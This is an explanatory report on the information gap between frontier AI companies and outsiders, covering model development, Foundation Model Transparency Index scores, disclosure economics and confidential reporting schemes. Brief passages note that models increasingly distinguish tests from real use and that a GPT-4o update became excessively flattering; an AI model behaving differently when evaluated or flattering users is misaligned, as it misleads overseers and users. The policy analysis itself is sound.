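# The information gap between frontier AI companies and everyone else, and how to narrow it

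## What frontier AI companies know that governments and the public do not

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each company knows a good deal about its own models that outsiders do not, including what went into them, how they behaved in tests, what went wrong during development and what customers now do with them. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision has relevant facts that the other lacks. Governments and the public have a stake in decisions such as whether a model is safe to release and what rules should apply to it, but they mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them.

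### How companies build and test a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material from across the internet. During pre-training, the model processes this material while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations used is called training compute, and laws use it as a rough proxy for capability. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it further examples in particular fields, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones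 they don't. They keep testing it until it meets their specifications. Finally, they build a product around the model and monitor how it performs in use. ChatGPT, for instance, adds a chat interface and web access to several underlying models.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some, called benchmarks, work like exams, with a fixed set of questions and a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Companies rely partly on evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model.

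### What the companies hold

Every stage leaves records that stay with the company. It knows which datasets it used, how it acquired and filtered them, and how much compute the training took. The data matters to copyright holders and to anyone worried about safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning dangerous information about biological threats. Outsiders who cannot inspect the data have one less way to judge what a model might have learned.

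The company also has all its internal test results, including unpublished ones, and knows what safety problems came up in development and how well the fixes worked. It knows about capabilities it has not released. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, and their staff may work with those systems long before they are released, or even if they never are.

Once a model is released, its developer also holds the records of how people use it. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established. The logs of those conversations are the best available evidence of what the models do outside a test. Companies sometimes publish anonymised summaries, but the panel notes that AI producers have no common standard for analysing usage while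 protecting privacy, which makes different companies' summaries hard to compare. Incidents, where a system causes serious harm or nearly does, often show up in the same logs, so the company may well be the first to learn of them and for some time the only one.

### What nobody knows yet

Frontier AI companies do not fully understand their own models. Bengio and colleagues distinguish information asymmetries from gaps in scientific understanding, and anyone designing a remedy should do the same. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often cannot trace why a particular input led to a particular output. They cannot give a robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as makers of other safety-critical products often must. Test results are also a poor guide to real-world behaviour, partly because models increasingly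 distinguish tests from ordinary use. A law can oblige a company to hand over its test results, but more research is needed to make those results more informative.

The two problems overlap, though. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. If some harms surface only in deployment, the evidence needed to close the scientific gap is in usage records, and some of that gap persists because outside scientists cannot access them.

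### How concentration produces the asymmetry

Any manufacturer knows more about its product than its customers do. In the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, independent assessors narrow this gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that frontier AI has no standardised, rigorous equivalent, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The cost of frontier AI development contributes to its concentration in a few companies, which makes the problem worse.

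Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities and most companies cannot afford. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 91% of the notable AI models that appeared in 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, compared with 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Markets further up the supply chain are even more concentrated. ASML in chip-making machines, TSMC in leading-edge production and NVIDIA in chip design each have at least 80%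 of their global market.

The totals for notable models overstate how many firms can build a frontier model, because many notable models are nowhere near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, has used "notable" for any model that meets one of several criteria, such as a state-of-the-art score, more than 1,000 citations or a million monthly users. The computing figures cover only known clusters, so the information gap also limits how well concentration can be measured.

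The high cost of training also prevents the usual check on a scientific claim, having someone else repeat the work. Universities can't afford to train a comparable model and find out for themselves how a choice of data or a safety technique affects the result. The test results, the usage logs and the engineers who understand them therefore accumulate inside a few firms. This happens even without a conspiracy, because the models are built and run in only a few places.

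Outsiders largely see what the companies choose to show them. Companies design most of the methods that others use to judge their models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers decide to share, although the law now requires some disclosures. The gap may also be self-reinforcing, because access to a frontier model is becoming important for building the next one, which helps the companies that already have the best models stay ahead.

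Open-weight models narrow the gap, because anyone can download their trained parameters and then run and study them without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. This lag is a rough measure of how far independent study trails the frontier, at least for cyber capabilities. It is counted from public release, so the companies' unreleased systems are further ahead. The weights also don't reveal the training data or how people use other companies' closed models.

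### From publication to withholding

Mulani and Whittlestone note in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that AI labs used to disclose compute requirements and details of model design when they released a large new model. That changed with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without sharing either, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone expected secrecy to increase as capabilities advanced. They also expected a longer delay between a company developing a capability and the world hearing about it, because careful testing before release takes time.

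Competition soon became a standard reason for withholding information. Meta said in a copyright case over Llama 2 that it had intentionally withheld the model's mix of training data "for competitive reasons", even though anyone could download the weights. A few developers still publish nearly everything, but Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate the most advanced models. Researchers now score companies on their openness, most prominently in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

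Companies have real trade secrets to protect, and publishing certain details could help an attacker. But nondisclosure can also conceal the use of unlicensed material, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work. Safety is also a much weaker reason for withholding information from a government team with proper security than for withholding it from the public. Relying on that difference, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that companies give a small UK government unit confidential reports on capabilities and compute, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before deployment. They noted that lab leaders had said they were willing to share sensitive details with policymakers.

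### Three groups of outsiders

Some outsiders are much better placed than others to learn what a frontier AI company knows. The company's home government is the best placed because it can pressure the company directly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, which was vetting AI products for cybersecurity risks. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. That October a federal task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the government does not rely only on informal requests.

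Even so, a company's home government can only ask about what it has heard of. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, raises the possibility that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. To address this, it proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers.

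Other governments need the company's cooperation and, in practice, its home government's tolerance. This is true even of Britain, which is probably the best equipped of them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment, but points out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. Goodwill was not enough in September 2026. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the British testers its Mythos 5.1 model. One reason a senior official gave was that "they're American companies".

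The Telegraph reported in October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British access may therefore have recovered, but those few weeks showed that it depends on US government decisions. Most countries have no comparable institute.

Members of the public, including nearly all academic researchers, have the least access. They can query released models, read what companies publish and experiment on open-weight models. They can use a model before its public release only if a company invites them. To seek more information, they can go to court.

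### Seven sources of asymmetry

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines past and current lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, and identifies seven things that developers and deployers have and their challengers lack.

| Source | What it covers | Why the lack of it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, internal activations, outputs, or a channel for sending queries | Without it a challenger cannot test the system directly, and training a copy costs too much |
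| Data | Pre-training and fine-tuning data, human feedback, benchmark data | It is expensive to gather, and companies treat it as proprietary or private |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions and organisational knowledge | Outsiders can hardly infer it, and companies guard it closely because it reveals so much |
| Post-deployment information | Logs and traces of actual use | It is the main source on real behaviour, and companies may not retain it |
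| Expertise | People who can build, test and interpret such systems | A challenger needs them to frame a precise request and to rebut technical claims |
| Compute | Processing power for tests or retraining | A shortage limits which analyses are feasible |
| Infrastructure | Tools for developing and analysing models | Outsiders can work without it, but with much more difficulty |

Cen and colleagues argue that expertise, compute and infrastructure matter as much as the model and the data, which are the usual focus of debates about access. The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft supports this. OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data for their articles. The *Times* reported that gathering evidence took more than 150 hours of work. Then the programs and search results stored on one machine disappeared, and the two sides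 disagreed about who was at fault. Although the plaintiffs had access to the data, they had to use unfamiliar tools on a system that OpenAI had built.

The "privatization of proof" in the title refers to a situation where a private party controls the evidence and can demand that a challenger justify any request for access, even though the justification lies in that evidence. Two cases about TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA, illustrate this. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant the program's source code, reasoning that published articles and patents already described the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access. The defence there could point to FST, another program of the same type, whose code excluded certain weakly informative data. FST's documentation did not reveal this exclusion, which experts later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The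 defence knew about it only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of FST's code. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings where the parties fought over source code.

This carries over only partly to government oversight. DNA software is very different from a frontier model, and a regulator with statutory powers may not need to justify each request to a judge, which would make the trap considerably weaker. The problems in the last three rows of the table would remain, because an agency can obtain every document it asks for and still lack the staff and machines to make sense of them. More encouragingly, Cen and colleagues point out that different kinds of access can often substitute for one another. If a company refuses to open up the model, an agency may be able to answer much the same question with fuller documentation and enough compute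 for systematic testing, at less risk to the company's secrets.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before acting, but if they wait until it is clear, people may be exposed to harm in the meantime and it may be too late to act. If they act early, they may entrench a rule that doesn't work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Bengio and colleagues both treat this "evidence dilemma" as central to governing AI.

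Training compute is an example of the second danger. Several governance schemes use it to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when answering, which a threshold based on training does not count. The technology also moves faster than legislation, which typically takes years. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

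Information asymmetry makes the dilemma worse than it has to be. Some evidence is late because researchers must wait for harms to appear or for someone to invent a test that measures the right thing. Other evidence already exists in company files and is late only for outsiders. Disclosure can shorten the second delay without a government first having to decide how dangerous the technology is. That makes it an attractive early step, and China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce disclosure measures.

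Mulani and Whittlestone warn that a reporting scheme could discourage labs from running evaluations that might reveal risks, because a company has nothing to report if it doesn't run a test. They suggest giving companies specific assurances about how governments may use the information, possibly including some protection from liability. But promises not to act on the information would make it less useful to governments.

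## Measuring how much companies disclose

We can only tell whether a disclosure rule has worked if we know how much companies disclosed before it. The most detailed measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the term includes frontier models and many smaller ones. The index scores each developer out of 100 for what it makes public about its flagship model.

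The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced the latest results. Its title fairly describes the largest companies, but the 17-point drop overstates the decline because both the questions and the set of companies changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* appeared in a journal in 2026, so citations of Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the same scores. The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. They are useful as a baseline because they predate August 2026, when penalties under the EU's AI Act were due to begin.

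### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-four concern the inputs to a model, such as data, labour, compute and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. One indicator covers how much compute the final training run used, and another covers whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. All indicators count equally, so disclosing an organisation chart adds as much to a company's score as disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks.

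The researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report answering every indicator, and seven did. Others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers then wrote reports themselves for six companies they considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, and counted only official company statements.

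An AI agent also searched the same sources. On average, it found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that the team had found on 8. Experts still had to remove its false finds. Even so, the result suggests that careful human searches overlook quite a lot, and that companies can publish information that hardly anyone outside will find.

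Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many went on to argue their case in emails and meetings. Companies clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A score therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into the exercise. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all thirteen reports, so anyone can check an individual point. It comes from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that houses the index.

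### What the 2025 scores show

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The thirteen companies fell into three clusters. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what is in a model before they build on it. Their models also cost much less: IBM puts the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer puts its own at $7–8 million, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier AI company could do so at the same commercial cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs.

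Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five score between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights, and they average 30.

The average company earned the following shares of the available points on the most opaque topics.

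| Topic | Share of points | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies disclose nothing about size, languages or subject matter, and give no access |
| Usage data | 25% | No company gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model |
| Compute, energy and water | 26% | Only IBM and Writer state the compute of the final training run |
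| Impact | 29% | Little on which products, businesses and governments use the model |
| Data acquisition | 31% | Only IBM names its sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |

Companies did far better on acceptable use policies (69%), release practices (69%) and safeguards for customers who build on the model (75%). A customer or a company lawyer would want most of this in writing anyway. The same incentive shows up in test results. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models can do, which help sell the models, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, also finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

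Even the capability results are hard to interpret. No company disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from training on the answers. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

### How much of the fall is real

The simplest correction is to compare only the nine companies that appear in both years. Some passages of the paper give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in 2025, but only the figures below reproduce the published average.

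| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who drafted the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
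| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

The average score fell by 17.2 points, from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Among the companies scored in both years, it fell by 6.1 points, about 35% of the overall drop. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 63, and one of them, a collaboration between BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had been that year's top scorer with 85. The four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

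The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report, but in 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not. The average for the other seven fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1.

That correction probably goes too far. Mistral's flagship model had open weights in 2024 and closed weights in 2025, which is a loss of openness however anyone collects the data. Refusing to write a report also withholds information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues compared companies that wrote reports with those that didn't on six indicators that are inherently public, such as open weights or terms of use, where a failed search can't explain a low score. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and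 the others averaged 3.5, so the others do seem to be less open in general.

The nine-company average also hides differences between companies. Seven of the nine scored lower, but gains at IBM and Writer offset nearly half of their combined losses. The five Frontier Model Forum members matter most for the information gap. Their average rose from 38.0 in 2023 to 49.6 in 2024, then fell to 38.4 in 2025, a drop about two-thirds as large as the headline one.

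The changes to the questions are harder to correct for. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised versions of old ones and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same things in both years could therefore lose points. Other rules became more lenient. Companies now have to disclose only the five largest sources of each type of data, and a company that lacks a piece of information generally gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that has it. To know how much of the remaining 6.1 points these changes explain, someone would have to rescore the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions.

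Individual disclosures that stopped are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the compute it used for one model, but disclosed neither for the next. Meta said how many chips it used for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours. These changes don't depend on how scores are averaged. Together with the Forum members' scores, they make a convincing case that the largest developers became less open, though the industry as a whole changed much less than the headline suggests.

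The earlier rise in the average score from 37 to 58 also needs careful interpretation. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, kept the 2023 indicators but asked companies for reports for the first time. In response, companies released information that had not been public, which added 14.2 points to the average and accounted for most of the rise. A standard list of questions and some publicity got these results without any legal force, which is encouraging for anyone designing a disclosure scheme. But participation dropped a year later, which shows that such results are fragile when answering is voluntary.

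Anyone using the index to judge a new law should therefore choose the companies and indicators before seeing the results, and read the reports as well as the totals. The next edition could be a good test of one such law, because Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the template the EU now requires for public summaries of training data.

### What a score leaves out

A company earns points for its statements, and the researchers do not inspect its data or computers to verify them. They also disregard reports from journalists and other outsiders, which keeps the scoring consistent but means that a company can earn a point for a claim that outsiders have contradicted. The information that earns a point may also not be very useful. Eight companies list the safeguards they added to their models after the main training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evidence of how well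 the safeguards work.

The index measures only what companies disclose publicly. If a company gave a government a confidential report on dangerous capabilities, as Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for the UK, officials would learn a lot, but the company's score would not change. This may distort comparisons between countries. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in ways that the indicators don't capture.

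The index also leaves out unreleased models, because it scores each company on one released flagship model. A company could score 100 without revealing that it was using a far more capable system internally.

The researchers have some ties to the companies and rules they study. The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, one of the index's leaders helped write the EU's Code of Practice for these models, and another author joined Google after the team had finalised the scores. The researchers disclose all of this in the paper and state that the industry partnerships did not affect the results. Readers who doubt this can check the published reports.

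### Other measures of openness

A simpler measure is whether developers release their training code. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, uses a February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database, which lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of these models without their training code and made the code for 4 open source. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. This measure is cruder than the transparency index, but its criterion stays the same from year to year.

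Missing disclosures have also started to distort statistics on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because developers stopped reporting the size of their biggest models rather than because models stopped growing.

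Companies' average score on the transparency index's compute questions rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 26% in 2025, although the questions and companies changed here too. IBM and Writer earned every compute point in 2025, while the other companies averaged 12%. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

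Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute when developers don't disclose it. Where it can, it bases the estimate on the chips the developer used and how they were used, or counts the operations implied by the model's design and the amount of training data. Otherwise, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is the least reliable because scores also depend on how long a model computes when it answers. With only a rough estimate, outsiders can't be sure whether a model near a legal compute threshold is above it.

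Open-weight models have a similar gap. In August 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases. Its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), says that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source. Full release is possible, though, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

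Limits on research publication are the hardest to measure. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI papers worldwide is still growing, but that total is a poor measure of what a few frontier AI companies hold back. The documents that accompany their products are more informative. Meta published a technical report with Llama 2 but none with Llama 4. OpenAI explained how it detects and punishes misuse in its documentation for GPT-4, but gave much less detail for o3. Only about half of the thirteen companies describe the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions of the index. Regularly counting which documents appear with each major release would show whether these examples are part of a trend. The count would still miss research that a company finishes but decides not to publish, because outsiders usually can't know it exists.

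## Deciding what should be disclosed, and to whom

In theory, companies with good safety records would disclose them without a law, because they gain by proving how safe they are. Their disclosure makes silent companies look worse, which pushes those companies to disclose too, one after another. Economists call this "unraveling", and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed the argument in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the theory alongside evidence from health care, education and finance, and finds that unraveling often doesn't happen. The reasons it fails also help explain why frontier AI companies keep so much to themselves.

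### The unraveling argument

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company has which, so they assume that any company that doesn't disclose its score has the average score of all the companies that don't.

Suppose five companies score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and outsiders know the scores but not which company has which. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume each company has the average score of 50, so the companies with 70 and 90 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes as well. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes. Only the company with 10 is still silent, and outsiders can work out its score by elimination.

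Now suppose that disclosing hurts a company as much as losing 25 points would, because it must pay for tests, help its rivals or risk a lawsuit. It will publish only if its score is more than 25 points above the average of the silent companies.

| Companies still silent | Their average | Best silent score minus 25 | What the best one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 65 | Discloses |
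| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 45 | Discloses |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 25 | Stays silent |

The process stops with three companies silent. Outsiders treat all three as a 30, which overrates the worst company and underrates the one with 50. If the burden of disclosing is below 10 points, only the worst company stays silent. Each further 10 points silences one more, and above 40 points nobody discloses. Reducing that burden, for example with a standard form or a promise of confidentiality, could therefore draw out information without compelling anyone.

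### Why it fails for AI

Unraveling also depends on outsiders noticing silence and treating it as a bad sign. Brendel's review of field and laboratory studies of voluntary disclosure found that buyers systematically fail to infer bad quality from silence, especially in complex markets. Sellers mostly respond rationally by keeping quiet.

A company must also be able to prove its score, but AI safety has no single agreed score, and outsiders struggle to check the claims companies make. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published tests of its o1-preview model for biological risks. The analyst couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed ways to make such claims easier to verify, including third-party audits,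 red-teaming, rewards for finding safety flaws and shared records of incidents. Until such checks are routine, a careful company gets little credit for an honest report, because a careless company can publish a report that looks much the same.

A company's silence is also ambiguous. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing its safety test results, and Transformer notes that until then outsiders didn't know whether Google had tested the model at all. If some companies haven't run a test, a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. A company may also stay silent because it is unsure how its audience will react, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. For example, a model's strong hacking ability might attract a cybersecurity customer but alarm a regulator.

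Sometimes no company in an industry wants to disclose its product's harms. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harms even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Any disclosure would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company could have the same problem if it proved that its model was the least dangerous of a dangerous group.

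The strongest reason to doubt that markets will produce enough disclosure is that much of the potential harm falls on people other than the customers. Someone who loses their savings in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, so they can't respond by no longer buying it. This problem would remain even if customers were perfectly informed and every claim were easy to check. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that customers actually know little about the expected harm of AI systems. They could wait to see which systems fail, but that would expose both them and the public to the failures.

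Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, as Mulani and Whittlestone warned. It can also distort behaviour. Surgeons whose results appear on report cards, for example, may avoid the sickest patients, and companies may improve what they have to report and neglect the rest. Anyone drafting a rule for AI should therefore consider requiring certain tests as well as the publication of results, and should leave testers some room to look beyond the required list.

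### When a warning helps a rival

AI companies have another reason to stay silent. If they warn that a model is dangerous, rivals also learn that it is powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but companies do react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

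*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) mathematically models a laboratory's decision whether to publish solid evidence of a hazard. Publication lets defenders protect themselves, but it may also lead a rival to speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it withholds more often. In a worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

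Paying laboratories more to publish can backfire. In the example, a larger reward increases the number of warnings by about 80%, but the rival then speeds up every time. Accidents become more likely than they would be with no warnings.

In the example, adding a confidential channel reduces accident risk by more than six times as much as public warnings alone. The laboratory can then tell defenders without telling the rival, although a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and gives only two-thirds as much protection. Nearly a third of dangerous findings now reach defenders, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

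Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages aren't predictions. The model also assumes that confidential reports never leak to the rival. But the reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If companies stay silent because rivals would learn from what they disclose, they have less to lose by reporting confidentially.

### The case for withholding, and the replies

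Companies' most familiar reason for secrecy is commercial. A better training method is very valuable while competitors don't have it, and a company that expected to lose that advantage immediately would have less reason to invest in finding one. But outsiders can judge many risks without knowing the method. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes incident reports that describe the hazardous use of a model and leave out its architecture, training methods, compute and data. Companies can also clearly disclose some information and still run a business. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications for how their models should behave.

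Publication can also help people who want to do harm. If a model can explain a new way to make a biological weapon, health agencies need to know that it can, but publishing the explanation would be reckless. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in an expert workshop favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Computer security researchers have spent decades developing similar norms for software flaws. Anthropic drew on these in April, when it told the public about its model's abilities but used coordinated disclosure for unpatched vulnerabilities, giving the details first to the people who could fix them.

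Theft by foreign states is a more serious worry than it was a few years ago. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China's motives for stealing AI technology were growing because leading models now offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Model weights, algorithms and the practical knowledge of how to train a model are all targets. The risk of theft is a good argument against publishing any of them, and for sending sensitive reports only to agencies that can protect them. It is a weaker argument for hiding what a model can do, because secrecy can make theft more attractive. Lohn points out that Mythos wasn't available for anyone to test, so China would have to steal it to learn its capabilities.

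Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment also discourages disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may not want to reveal test results showing that their own safeguards are weak. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests removing a company's name from reports that go to other developers and outside experts, while giving trusted government agencies the full version. Both ideas make disclosure less risky for companies, but a broad safe harbour could also let a company escape responsibility for its conduct by reporting it. A narrower one would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for the underlying conduct.

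These arguments justify withholding only particular details from particular people, so the practical question is who should receive what.

### Choosing the audience

Published information reaches competitors, criminals and foreign governments as well as customers, journalists, academics and voters. The advantage of publishing is that nobody has to guess in advance who will spot a mistake. OpenAI's own tests failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Transformer suggests that outside experts might have noticed the problem if they had seen the testing plans. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends starting with requirements to publish, and combining them with independent verification and whistleblower protection.

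A government can receive information in confidence and has powers that the public lacks. If evaluators find that a model has become much better at hacking, the agency that receives their report can pass it to one that protects critical infrastructure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* adds that companies could send the most dangerous findings to only some agencies. The main drawback of confidential reporting is that the government might do nothing, or use the information for its own purposes, without the public knowing. CSET accepts that officials may sometimes want to stay vague about frontier capabilities while they prepare a response, but warns that too much secrecy could cause international mistrust and prevent civil society from responding.

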